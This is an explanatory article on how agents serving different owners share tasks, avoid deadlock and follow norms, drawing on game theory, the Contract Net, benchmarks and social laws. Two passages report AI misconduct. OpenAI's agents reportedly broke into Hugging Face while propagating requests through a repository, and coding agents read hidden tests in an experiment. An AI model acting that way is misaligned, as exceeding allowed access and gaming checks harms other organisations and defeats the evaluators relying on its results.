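# Norms for cooperation among software agents on a shared network: benevolent and greedy help, and how norms are represented and enforced

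## Agents with different owners on one network

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal someone has set for it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The designer, who builds the agent and determines how it behaves, is often someone else. For example, when a traveller uses an assistant to book her flights, she is its principal and the company that sells it is its designer. A shared network consists of machines, data and channels that the agents of several principals use and that none of those principals fully controls. Agents on such a network can share work, wait for one another's results, get in one another's way or exploit one another. Since the 1980s, researchers on multi-agent systems (the branch of computer science that studies groups of such programs) have asked what standards of conduct would keep such a network useful and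 how to make agents follow them.

An invented example will serve throughout. Three firms share a data store, and each has an agent working there. Agent A, from the first firm, has to analyse a table of deliveries by the end of the day, but it cannot start until someone cleans the table, which is full of duplicate rows and mixed date formats. Agent B, from the second firm, has the tools to clean it. Agent C, from the third firm, had a process crash overnight and leave a lock on a file. A lock is a marker that keeps other programs from writing to a file while one program is changing it. A process normally removes its lock when it ends, but C's process crashed before doing so, and the file is still closed to everybody.

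### One owner or several

If a single firm owned A, B and C, this would be an ordinary engineering problem. An engineer could let all three agents read the same files, rank their jobs, and have B clean the table immediately. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) name Claude Teams, CrewAI and AutoGen as agent swarms with one principal. They contrast these with "agentic societies", where the agents represent independent principals and coordinate without a human in the loop.

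When agents serve different principals, much of the information each agent uses is private. B's agent can see its own firm's job queue and costs, but A's agent cannot. The personal agents now on sale hold more sensitive material. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things two of them can access. Chugh and colleagues acknowledge that a shared store of notes, which every agent reads and updates, would make coordination simpler, but it is infeasible where each agent has to keep its own context private. A's agent therefore learns about B's queue only what B's agent discloses in its messages, and it may have no way to check them.

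The principals' goals also only partly align. All three firms gain from a store that works, but A's firm wants the table clean today, and B's firm would pay for the computing time. Classical distributed algorithms let a set of machines agree on a single state even when some of them fail, but they do not settle a case like this, because the principals care which agreement their agents reach.

Finally, nobody can command all the agents. A's owner cannot restart C's process or read its logs. No one can train good conduct into every agent at once either, since each principal picks its own model and harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and messages. Chugh and colleagues use the word "faulty" for any agent that is incompetent, temporarily unavailable, misconfigured, compromised or malicious. This broad definition is useful here because an abandoned lock looks much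 the same to A and B in most of those cases.

Single ownership does not guarantee orderly conduct either. In July 2026 large groups of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during what Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) describes as training and evaluation work. According to OpenAI, one agent that could not obtain a file had left a request in an internal repository meant for distributing software, and other agents found the request and began posting their own. OpenAI had the authority to stop all of those agents, inspect their records and change how it trained them, but no organisation has that authority over A, B and C.

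### From one designer to many

Early work on groups of programs assumed a single designer. In distributed problem solving, the original concern of distributed artificial intelligence, the designer split a problem among several machines and could decide at design time what goals each would pursue. If a behavior was good for the whole system, the designer built it into every machine.

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, dropped the assumption of earlier system designers that agents share a common interest. They modelled agents with disparate goals that can communicate and make promises, and showed that a deal-making mechanism lets them coordinate some mutually beneficial activity that they otherwise could not. In his own account of the period, on a page at Hebrew University, Rosenschein credits this line of work with extending the field to self-interested agents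 and coining the term "benevolent agents" for the components of the earlier systems.

In the mid-1990s, Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was building "softbots", programs that dealt with network resources on a person's behalf, and the first handheld digital assistants had gone on sale. Researchers began to ask how one person's assistant would arrange a meeting with assistants from other manufacturers. No company could set the preferences of all those machines, but the companies could agree on rules of interaction, designed so that a program looking after its own user would gain little from manipulation.

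Personal agents of roughly this kind became consumer products in 2026. Meta's Muse passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. OpenAI followed with Dots, which *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) describes as a consumer tool that connects to the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Chugh and colleagues also list OpenClaw, NanoClaw, Hermes and Instinct.

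Exame reported on 3 December 2026 that Dots had no specific function for messaging other Dots. Samir Ahmed, who leads the technical work on them, said that OpenAI wanted one but was not actively working on it. In October, Meta previewed a Personal Agent Protocol, which it developed with the company Sierra and other partners to connect a person's agent with businesses. Linking one person's Muse to another's is a different project.

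Much of the evidence so far comes from trials. In Anthropic's Project Deal, 69 employees each had an agent with a budget of $100 to trade second-hand goods. The agents posted offers and counter-offers without consulting the employees on each decision. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods. In parallel rounds, the more capable models got better terms, and the participants did not always notice the difference. Project Deal is good evidence that agents can bargain for different people under a careful host, but Anthropic recruited its own staff and set the rules in advance, so the results are weak evidence about an open network. A pilot between two firms is closer to the example of A, B and C. Agents of the distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods exchanged information to find products and follow sales, while each firm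 kept its tools and internal data separate. The source is a case study by Google Cloud, which has an interest in the technology.

The pilot used Agent2Agent, or A2A, a standard that Google created in 2025 for presenting an agent's abilities, passing it tasks and following its replies. (The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data.) The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports over 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year before, with integrations at Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud service. The project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). But Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. An organisation can support a standard without running anything on it, so Rijo's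 figure is probably the better guide to practice among AI firms. It is a weak guide to use in other industries, where the Linux Foundation also reports production deployments.

### What counts as a norm

A2A and its competitors let agents reach each other but do not specify how the agents should then behave. Chugh and colleagues found that even honest, competent agents often failed at a task as simple as scheduling a meeting, and concluded that the agents probably need shared norms.

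A norm is a standard of conduct that others expect an agent to follow but that the agent can break. In the invented data store, one norm is that an agent removes its lock when it has finished with a file. C's agent broke this norm, though nobody intended it to.

A protocol specifies which messages agents may send, who may send them and in what order. The store might have a protocol that requires an agent to accept or refuse a request to clean a table before any work starts, but that rule doesn't determine whether B should accept.

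A preference is one party's ranking of outcomes. B's firm may prefer to run cleaning jobs at night, when computing time is cheap. If B runs one at noon instead, A and C have no grounds for complaint.

A hard technical limit gives agents no choice about whether to comply. If the store's software rejects every upload above ten gigabytes, no agent can exceed the limit, so none deserves credit for respecting it.

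Norms and protocols overlap. In one example of a communication norm from Chugh and colleagues, agents must answer a scheduling proposal with an acceptance or a counter-proposal. By the definition above, that rule is also a protocol. "Protocol" means that the rule governs messages and their order, while "norm" describes how the rule binds agents. A protocol works as a norm if the other agents merely expect the right sequence, but it becomes a hard limit if the network discards every message that comes out of turn.

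In 2026, the venture investor Dorothy Chang invited 22 founders and investors to dinner at a New York restaurant and opened a chatroom in which 14 of their agents could talk at the same time. The Indian Express reports that she limited the chat to 30 minutes and set rules, including that agents should post no links and should share only information their humans had permitted them to share. The time limit needs no cooperation from the agents if the room closes automatically. The rule about links does need their cooperation, although a filter that deleted links would make it a hard limit too. The permission rule seems much harder to enforce with a filter, because whether an owner has agreed to disclose a fact is part of the private context of that owner's agent and may not be apparent from the message.

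### When self-interest works against everyone

Whether agents will follow a norm depends partly on what they or their principals would gain by breaking it. Game theory provides terms for describing these incentives. It defines a game as a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions.

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) describes a game between two people who are the only users of the internet. Each chooses either a correct or a defective implementation of TCP, the protocol that governs internet traffic. When packets arrive fast enough to cause congestion, a correct implementation uses TCP's back-off mechanism to slow down until the congestion subsides, while a defective one keeps sending. Each user's payoff is the negative of their average delay in milliseconds, and the first user's payoff is listed first.

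| | Second user: correct | Second user: defective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First user: correct** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **First user: defective** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If the second user runs the correct version, the first user has a delay of 1 ms with the correct version and none with the defective one. If the second user runs the defective version, the first user's delay is 4 ms with the correct version and 3 ms with the defective one. The defective version is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define in *Dominant Strategies* as a strategy that dominates all the others. The second user faces the same delays, so both run the defective version and both wait 3 ms.

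That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which lecture notes from UMBC define as a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can strictly benefit from changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may also choose at random among their actions. This game has exactly one. *Pareto Optimality*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines an outcome as Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is at least as good for every player and strictly better for some player. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both users would be better off at 1 ms. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one user waits 4 ms and the other not at all, so a Pareto-optimal outcome is not necessarily fair.

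A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs can be any numbers with *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*, where *a* is each agent's payoff when both cooperate, *b* is the payoff for a lone cooperator, *c* is the payoff for a lone defector, and *d* is each agent's payoff when both defect. Some definitions also require *a* > (*b* + *c*)/2, which guarantees that mutual cooperation yields the largest total payoff.

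Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that letting the users talk beforehand changes nothing, since each still does better by defecting whatever the other has announced. Rosenschein and Genesereth's finding about communication is compatible with this, because their agents also have a mechanism for making deals. Repetition does not help perfectly rational players either if they know which round is the last. They defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is infinite or uncertain.

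Some problems on a network are coordination games rather than dilemmas. The players want the same thing and only have to match. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Once drivers settle on a side, nobody gains by switching. If A, B and C need a common date format, a norm that names one should be enough. If each of them can speed up its own work by flooding a busy store with repeated requests, the payoffs may resemble the TCP game's. In that case, naming the right conduct will not be enough, and something has to change the payoffs or remove the option.

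Two things complicate applying this to present agents. First, the players in the TCP game are the people who choose the software, and in the data store too, a principal or designer may make the decisive choice long before the agent runs. Second, the theory assumes that players act effectively on their payoffs. Agents built on language models interpret ambiguous messages, and Chugh and colleagues saw them miss available agreements that they had every reason to reach. Payoffs can show where agents might be tempted, but they are a poor guide to whether well-meaning agents will manage to cooperate.

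Clearing C's lock would take B a little time and mostly benefit others. In *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Mohamed and Huhns mention removing locks left behind by failed processes as an opportunity for a software agent to act benevolently. They also found that researchers disagree about what "benevolent" means: some apply it to an agent that accepts every request, and others to one that shares its goals with the other agents. Mohamed and Huhns themselves reserve it for voluntary help without an immediate reward. "Greedy" also has several meanings. In the study of algorithms, it describes a procedure that always takes the best next step without looking ahead. Applied to conduct, it can mean helping only for immediate gain, or taking more than one's share. B could therefore clear the lock and be benevolent in one of these senses and greedy in another. Later sections treat the senses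 separately.

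## Sharing tasks and ordering prerequisites

Agent A's analysis depends on someone cleaning the table first. Coordination theory, which borrows from computer science, economics and the study of organisations, studies dependencies of this kind. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination.

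### How one task depends on another

Malone and Crowston list several common dependencies and the usual ways to manage each.

| Dependency | In the data store | Ways to manage it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and subtask | Cleaning and analysis both contribute to a report on deliveries | Choose a goal, then divide it into tasks |
| Shared resource | B's computing time can go to cleaning or to B's own job | First come, first served; priority order; budgets; a manager's decision; bidding |
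| Producer and consumer | B produces the clean table that A uses | Notification, sequencing and tracking; stocks of finished items; standard formats |
| Simultaneity | A should not read the table while B is rewriting it | Scheduling and synchronisation |

A prerequisite is a task whose result another task needs before it can start. Cleaning is a prerequisite of the analysis because A needs B's clean table to begin. B also has to deliver the table in a form that A can use. B could finish on time and still write the dates in a format that A's software cannot read. Using a standard format prevents this, as does asking A beforehand what it needs.

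Simultaneity covers tasks that must happen at the same time and tasks that must not. For example, if two processes read the same bank balance and each adds a deposit to it, the process that writes last erases the other's deposit, which locks are designed to prevent.

Malone and Crowston treat assigning tasks as a case of sharing a resource, because a worker's time is scarce. Any method for sharing a machine can therefore be used to assign work. Some of these methods are unavailable when the agents have different owners, because no manager can decide for A, B and C and nobody sets a budget for all three. The agents can still serve requests in order of arrival, agree on priorities or bid.

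Malone and Crowston also observed that a programmer usually has complete control over a program module's incentives, whereas people's motives are complicated and strongly affect how they coordinate. In this respect, agents with different principals are more like people than modules.

### Required results and helpful ones

A task can make another task possible or only make it easier. *Quantitative Modeling of Complex Computational Task Environments* (Decker and Lesser, 1993) represents this difference numerically. Its framework, TÆMS, assigns each executable task a duration and a maximum quality, where quality measures whatever matters in the setting, such as the precision or completeness of a result. One task affects another by changing the second task's duration and maximum quality.

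A task *enables* another if the second task's maximum quality is zero until the first is complete and its result is available. B's cleaning enables A's analysis. Even after B finishes, the analysis has a maximum quality of zero until A can access the clean table.

A task *facilitates* another if its result shortens the second task or improves its quality. For the duration, the relation is

new duration = *d* × (1 − *φR*),

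where *d* is the original duration, *φ* is a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the effect, and *R* is the share of the helping task's maximum quality that is available when the second task starts. Suppose that C has a list of corrected postcodes that could cut a third off A's three-hour analysis. With the whole list in hand at the start, A needs 2 hours. With a list of half the maximum quality it needs 2.5 hours. If the list arrives after A has started, Decker and Lesser's definition gives it no effect at all.

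A task *hinders* another if it makes the second task take longer and lowers its maximum quality. Decker and Lesser suggest this relation as a rough model of distraction. Another relation, *precedes*, combines enabling and facilitating. The second task is impossible until some of the first task's result exists, and then becomes quicker and better as more of that result arrives.

*TAEMS (continued)*, a University of Massachusetts page on the framework, calls enabling a "hard" relationship and facilitating a "soft" one. The difference determines how long an agent should wait. A must wait until the table is cleaned or get it cleaned some other way. The postcode list would save A an hour, so A should wait for it only if it will arrive within that time. An agent may get quicker service by claiming to require a result that would only be helpful, and a later section examines such lies.

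A depends on the cleaning, but not necessarily on B. If C also has suitable tools, A can choose between helpers and needs some way to find and compare them.

### Announcing a job and taking bids

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) designed a procedure for matching jobs to machines without a central controller. The agent handing out a job is its manager, and the agent that takes it on is the contractor. These roles apply only to that job, so an agent can manage one contract while working on another, and a contractor can split its job and contract out the parts to other agents.

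The manager first broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline for bids. For example, A might announce that it has a table of deliveries to clean, that bidders need permission to write to the store, that each bid must give a finishing time, and that bidding closes in ten minutes.

Other agents check whether they are eligible and rank the announcement against others they have received. In Smith's version, only an idle agent bids, and its bid describes its abilities relevant to the task. The manager ranks bids as they arrive and can award the contract as soon as one is satisfactory, without waiting for the deadline. The award message contains the data the contractor needs. The contractor then does the work, possibly sending interim reports, and sends a final report with the result.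 The manager can end the contract early with a termination message.

In Smith's own example, a network of sensors tracking vehicles, managers and contractors selected each other by different criteria. To reduce communication problems, each sensor node waited to hear several announcements before bidding on the one from the nearest manager. The managers could process signals but had no sensors, so each chose a set of bidders spread widely enough to cover its area.

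If an announcement brings no bids, the manager can't tell why. Smith therefore let the manager ask for an immediate answer stating whether an agent was busy, was ineligible or had ranked the task too low. A can wait and announce the task again if every agent is busy, but it has to loosen its conditions if they are all ineligible.

Bids in this protocol are binding, and an agent may have several outstanding at once, so it can win several jobs, which it queues in the order received. Smith accepted a somewhat uneven load to avoid the extra messages that refusals would require. This seems a more serious drawback on a network with several principals, since A might award the cleaning to B when B already has two other firms' jobs in its queue. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the job again.

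### What a job is worth

Smith's machines all worked on one problem. Kraus (2001) points out in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* that agents with a common goal need no inducement to bid or to do the work well. B's firm does need an inducement, and the obvious candidate is a price. Vidal notes in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the standard protocol does not specify how much to bid. A simple option is to bid the marginal cost, which is the cost of all the agent's tasks including the new one, minus the cost of the tasks it already has. If B has to load the deliveries table anyway, the marginal cost of cleaning it may be very low.

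Suppose an agent holds a job that would cost it $9 to do, and two other agents could do it for $4 and $6. If the $4 agent does the job at a price *p*, the holder saves 9 − *p* and the contractor earns *p* − 4. Both gain at any price between $4 and $9, and their combined gain is always $5. If the $6 agent does the job instead, the price must be between $6 and $9 for both to gain, and their combined gain is only $3.

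Kraus describes a version of the Contract Net for competing transport agents in which the manager announces a maximum price and pays the winning bidder the midpoint between that price and its bid. With a maximum of $9 and an honest bid of $4, the price is $6.50 and each side gains $2.50. But the bidder can do better by overstating its cost. If it bids $5.90, it still beats a rival at $6, and the price rises to $7.45. The manager has a similar incentive to announce a maximum below $9. If both exaggerate too much, they lose the deal. A manager that announces $7 will reject a bidder that claims to need $8, even though the real costs leave $5 to share.

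A second-price auction removes the bidder's reason to exaggerate. Kraus presents it for buyers, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When agents bid to do a job, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, here $6. The $4 agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it receives. Bidding $5 would still bring it $6, while bidding $7 would lose it the job and the $2 profit. The $6 agent could win only by bidding under $4, and it would then receive $4 for work that costs it $6.

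| Rule and conduct | Price | Holder saves | Contractor earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint, honest bid of $4 | $6.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Midpoint, inflated bid of $5.90 | $7.45 | $1.55 | $3.45 |
| Second price, honest bids | $6 | $3 | $2 |
| Second price, rival agrees to bid $9 | $9 | $0 | $5 |

One weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that the two bidders can collude to push the price up to the holder's limit and share the extra $3. Kraus also mentions that the auctioneer may lie. Here the holder runs the auction, so it could open both bids and claim that the second was $4.50. Sealed bids therefore need a third party or technical device that both sides trust. The argument for honest bidding also assumes that an agent knows its own costs, but an agent may not know how long a messy table will take to clean until it has started.

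Contractors may also drop out. Suppose the $4 agent has agreed to do the job for $6, but is then offered a more profitable job that leaves no time for this one. Sandholm and his colleagues, whose work Kraus summarises, proposed contracts that either party can leave by paying a penalty fixed in advance. They found that such contracts increase the expected total gain even when agents use the exit strategically.

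If the contractor leaves and the holder has to do the job itself, the holder spends $9 instead of $6, so a penalty of $3 covers its loss exactly. The contractor gives up a $2 profit and pays the $3 penalty, so it will leave only for a job that earns it more than $5. The total gain from the original deal is also $5, so the contractor leaves only when the new job creates more value than the old one. A penalty can't make a crashed contractor finish the job, and if the crash happens late in the day, the penalty may also fall well short of the cost of a missed deadline.

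### Which job goes first

Even when a contractor is willing to help, someone has to decide when it does the work. Suppose B can run only one job at a time. Cleaning the table takes 2 hours, and B's own job takes 4. A's analysis takes 3 hours and can't start until the table is clean. B can do its two jobs in either order.

| | Cleaning ends | B's own job ends | A's analysis ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
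| B cleans first | Hour 2 | Hour 6 | Hour 5 |
| B cleans last | Hour 6 | Hour 4 | Hour 9 |

If the cleaning is done first, A finishes four hours earlier and B two hours later. All the work is done by hour 6 instead of hour 9. A cannot finish before hour 5 in any order, because the analysis can't start until the cleaning is done.

Cleaning first is best overall as long as an hour's delay costs B's firm less than twice what it costs A's. Deadlines can change which order is best. Cleaning first makes B's job late if it is due at hour 5, and cleaning last makes A's report late if it is due at hour 8.

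A single owner would therefore have B clean first. B's firm, however, would lose two hours and gain nothing from the better total, so B needs another reason to agree. If an hour is worth $10 to each firm, A's firm could pay between $20 and $40 for the earlier slot and leave both better off. (The cleaning itself costs the same in either order.) B might also help without payment, either because its designer built it to or because it expects A to return the favour another day. Later sections examine both possibilities.

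### Waiting in a circle

Sometimes no order of tasks works. Suppose B will not clean the table until A specifies a date format, while A will not specify a format until it has seen a cleaned sample. Neither can start, so they are deadlocked. Anyone who could see the whole network would find the deadlock by drawing an arrow from each agent to the agent it is waiting for and looking for a closed loop. But each agent can usually see only its own arrow, and every agent in the loop may be working properly. C's abandoned lock produces no loop because C waits for nobody, and removing the lock frees all the agents waiting for C.

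The standard illustration is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to groups of five language-model agents and scored each group as a whole. The agents in a group were copies of one model. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held or wait.

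When all five agents acted at once and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%. With only 20 or 30 episodes per condition, the margins of error are wide, and GPT-5.2 is not clearly worse than random choice. The definition of deadlock is also broad. An episode counted as soon as all the forks were taken and no agent had two, although an agent could still have put one down. An episode also counted if the group had not eaten enough by step 30, so a group could fail because its agents waited too long.

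Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to reduce deadlock with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer. One round of messages before each action made almost no difference, and 87% of episodes still ended in deadlock. Three rounds reduced deadlock to zero, probably because the agents had time to see one another's plans and revise their own. Deadlock also fell to zero without any messages when even-numbered agents always took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This rule prevents a full circle of waiting, which can only form if every agent holds the fork on the same side.

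The researchers conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. This seems too strong, given that five models under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90%, and the researchers tested these remedies on only one of them. But the practical lesson for A, B and C is sound. A simple rule about the order in which to take locks can replace a long conversation. Identical copies may also be unusually prone to this failure because they tend to reach for the same side. Agents from different designers might happen to choose different sides.

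### Knowing only part of the plan

A cannot see B's queue. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) builds a theory on this limitation. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. A should not promise its firm a report at hour 5, because that depends on B. A can promise a report three hours after the clean table arrives, if it also tells the firm whose table it is relying on.

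Burgess concludes that an agent relying on another's result should expect that it may not come, and should arrange other suppliers. An agent that doesn't, he argues, has only its own policy to blame. This is sensible planning advice, and the Contract Net similarly allows a job to be announced again. It is less convincing as an account of responsibility when B is the only agent with the right tools. Burgess partly allows for this by treating moral blame as a separate matter. His paper offers no experiments.

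Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, tested what happens when each agent has only part of the plan. They recorded 1,902 runs in which agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small Python programs, in teams of one to eight in the main experiments and up to sixteen in an extension. In one experiment, they split a specification into four parts and distributed them among the agents. In another, the program was a chain of steps owned by different agents. Each agent knew its own step and the name of the step just before it, but not how long the chain was or where its step fell in the chain.

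One chain calculated invoices in eight steps. When eight agents held one step each, all ten runs failed because the agents never settled whether to round the amounts at every step or only at the end, though they discussed it in every run. A price of $10.36 with a 10% discount and then 20% tax comes to $11.18 if an agent rounds after the discount, and to $11.19 if it rounds only at the end. The problem was the rounding rule, not the order of the steps. The rule affected how two agents' work fit together, but neither agent was responsible for it, so each could follow its own instructions while the chain gave the wrong total.

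In the main runs, the agents could access the hidden tests, and Destefanis and Aste found teams reading them. This flaw affects the experiment's success rates, but it should have made success easier, so it is unlikely to explain ten failures out of ten. However, ten runs of one task are a small sample.

### Who divides the work

On a team with one principal, the principal can assign the tasks. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). They gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with twenty subtasks. In the most parallel projects, eighteen subtasks were independent, while in the most serial ones, sixteen depended on one another. All members of a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

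A rule from computing called Amdahl's law limits what any team can gain. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

For five agents, the speedup limit is about 3.6 times when 90% of the work is parallel and about 1.2 times when only 20% is. The experiment followed this pattern, with large speedups only on the parallel projects. On the serial projects, teams with preassigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

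Mieczkowski and colleagues then let the agents choose their own tasks and talk about them. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organising team was slower than one agent alone. Median test failures rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced teammates' finished files, and tried to write functions before their prerequisites existed. But faster agents could pick up tasks that slower ones had not reached, and the median wait for a team's slowest member fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds.

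Destefanis and Aste found that naming one agent coordinator in its instructions brought no reliable improvement. The other agents did not route their messages through it. The finding held in 244 further runs in which the researchers had sealed off the tests. It is compatible with the result for preassigned teams because those teams started with a division of labour that someone had already worked out, while the coordinator was given only a title.

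When Destefanis and Aste put eight agents on a specification with four parts, the four extra agents sent 62% of the messages, because they had no part of their own and had to ask the others for everything. Shared files cut the text that eight-agent teams produced by about 42% on the message-heavy task, but added work on the chained task.

Each of these teams had one principal and one goal, as did each group in DPBench. The experiments with several principals mentioned earlier tested other dependencies. In Project Deal, agents traded goods that already existed, so nobody had to finish a task before someone else could begin. The meeting-scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues, described in a later section, concern activities that must happen at the same time.

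Applying the single-principal results to A, B and C therefore takes some guesswork. The preassigned teams did best, but three separate firms have nobody to assign the tasks. The self-organising teams overwrote files and started too early even without a conflict of interest, and giving each agent a different employer would probably not prevent these errors. A's best substitute for preassignment is likely to be a narrow agreement with B, made before either starts, that specifies who owns each task, the date format, the rounding rule and when the table is due.

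## Interference between agents and rules that prevent it

A and B can agree on the date format and the deadline, but their agreement cannot bind C. C has no part in the delivery report, yet the work will stop if B has to save the clean table in a file that C has left locked. C has then interfered with B's task, and through it with A's.

Interference is an action by one agent that makes another agent's task harder or impossible, intentionally or not. Often the action removes a precondition, something that must be true before a task can start or continue, as when C closed the file. An agent can also use up a resource. If A fills the store, B has nowhere to save its output. Finally, an agent can undo another's result. If B writes all the dates with the day first and C's nightly job converts them back, B's work is lost.

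The definition needs a baseline for how hard the task would otherwise have been. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward each agent could expect if all the others followed a default policy, normally doing nothing. The drop from that baseline when the others pursue their own goals instead is a reasonable measure of interference. By this measure, B fails to help A by declining to clean the table but doesn't interfere, because A is no worse off than if B had never used the store.

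Competition differs from interference in that both agents want something only one of them can have. If B and another agent both bid to clean A's table, they are competing before either touches it. Competition often leads to interference, because one agent's success may use up what the other needed, but interference also happens without competition. For example, C's lock blocks A and B even though C wants nothing that either of them wants.

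Deliberate obstruction is interference that an agent chooses because it will hinder someone else. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis (2019) point out in *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents* that another system's presence alone can interfere with an agent's goals, so a blocked agent has little basis for inferring a motive. The motive still matters for what the agent does next, because a message will usually end accidental interference but will show a deliberate obstructor that the obstruction is working.

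C's lock fits the definition of interference because taking it was an action that immediately prevented B from writing to the file. Interference of this kind is normally brief and acceptable, so a norm can't simply forbid locks. The crash prolonged the interference, without any new action, by stopping the only process that would have ended it. To prevent this, a norm can limit how long locks last.

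### Laws fixed in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a building full of mobile robots. A project at Stanford planned to have about a hundred, with members of the department each programming their own. A single programmer could in principle plan for every encounter, but nobody controls all the robots, and the programmer would have to start again whenever one joined or left. The robots could instead resolve conflicts as they arose, by appealing to a central controller or negotiating with each other, but the controller might receive more appeals than it could handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

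Their proposal lies between these extremes. All the programmers obey a few restrictions, such as keeping their agents to the right of a path, and each can rely on the others to do the same. A social law is a set of such restrictions, which the designers fix before the agents run. The dining philosophers' rule about which fork to take first is an example.

Formally, a constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*), where *a* is an action and *φ* is a condition on the current state. An agent may not take action *a* when *φ* is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. In the data store, one constraint might pair the action "write to a file" with the condition "another agent holds the file's lock".

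A law also changes what an agent can predict. Shoham and Tennenholtz write *T*(*s*, *a*, *l*) for the set of states that may follow when an agent takes action *a* in state *s* under law *l*. The set can have several members because the outcome also depends on what other agents do. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or collide, but suitable rules remove the collision from the set. If law *l*₁ is stricter than law *l*₂, then *T*(*s*, *a*, *l*₁) is a subset of *T*(*s*, *a*, *l*₂). A stricter law therefore makes plans more reliable but leaves agents fewer actions to plan with.

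To judge whether a law strikes a good balance, designers choose a set of focal states, the states that an agent may need to reach. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, an agent in *s*₁ has a legal plan guaranteed to bring it to *s*₂, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law forbidding all movement would prevent every collision but would not be useful, because no robot could reach another focal state.

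Fernandez and colleagues give an example on a grid of four squares. A blue agent starts in the north-west corner and has to reach the south-east, while a red agent has to make the opposite trip. Each has two routes of equal length. If both choose by tossing a coin, they crash half the time. If a law allows only clockwise moves, blue travels through the north-east corner and red through the south-west, and both arrive.

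### Traffic rules for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out laws for robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares, like the aisles of a warehouse. Moving to the next square takes one unit of time, except that the first move after a stop takes *c* units, where *c* is greater than 1. Two robots collide if they are on the same square.

Traffic Law 1 is for robots that can't sense each other, and it sends them all around a single loop. They snake down the grid row by row and return to the top along the rightmost column. Every robot moves one square at a time in the same direction around the loop, so the gaps between them never change and they never collide. The law is useful but slow, since on a 10 by 10 grid a robot needs 99 moves to reach the square directly behind it.

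Traffic Law 2 is for robots that can sense adjacent squares, and it assumes that their number, *m*, grows no faster than the square root of *n*. One-way streets form a grid around blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* squares, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. Each robot plans its own route along the streets, changing direction only a few times, then enters the block that contains its destination.

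Inside the block, every robot goes along the bottom row to the same corner. From there it must take a shortest path to the opposite corner, and it picks one that passes through its destination. Each step brings it one square closer to the opposite corner, so a robot that set out earlier is always closer than one that set out later, and the two cannot be on the same square.

Before crossing the block, a robot also waits for slightly more than 2*n* units so that the robots ahead of it have time to reach their goals. It can switch off while it waits, so on a long trip it uses almost no more energy than it would if it were alone. Traffic Law 3 drops this wait and is faster if restarting takes few resources. Traffic Law 5 is for larger numbers of robots. It treats the whole grid as one block, and on every lap the robots cross it by a path they choose.

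The last column of the table gives the time for a trip of 1,000 moves on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, with *c* = 1.5 and smaller terms left out.

| Law | What a robot must sense | Time for a trip that takes *t* alone | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
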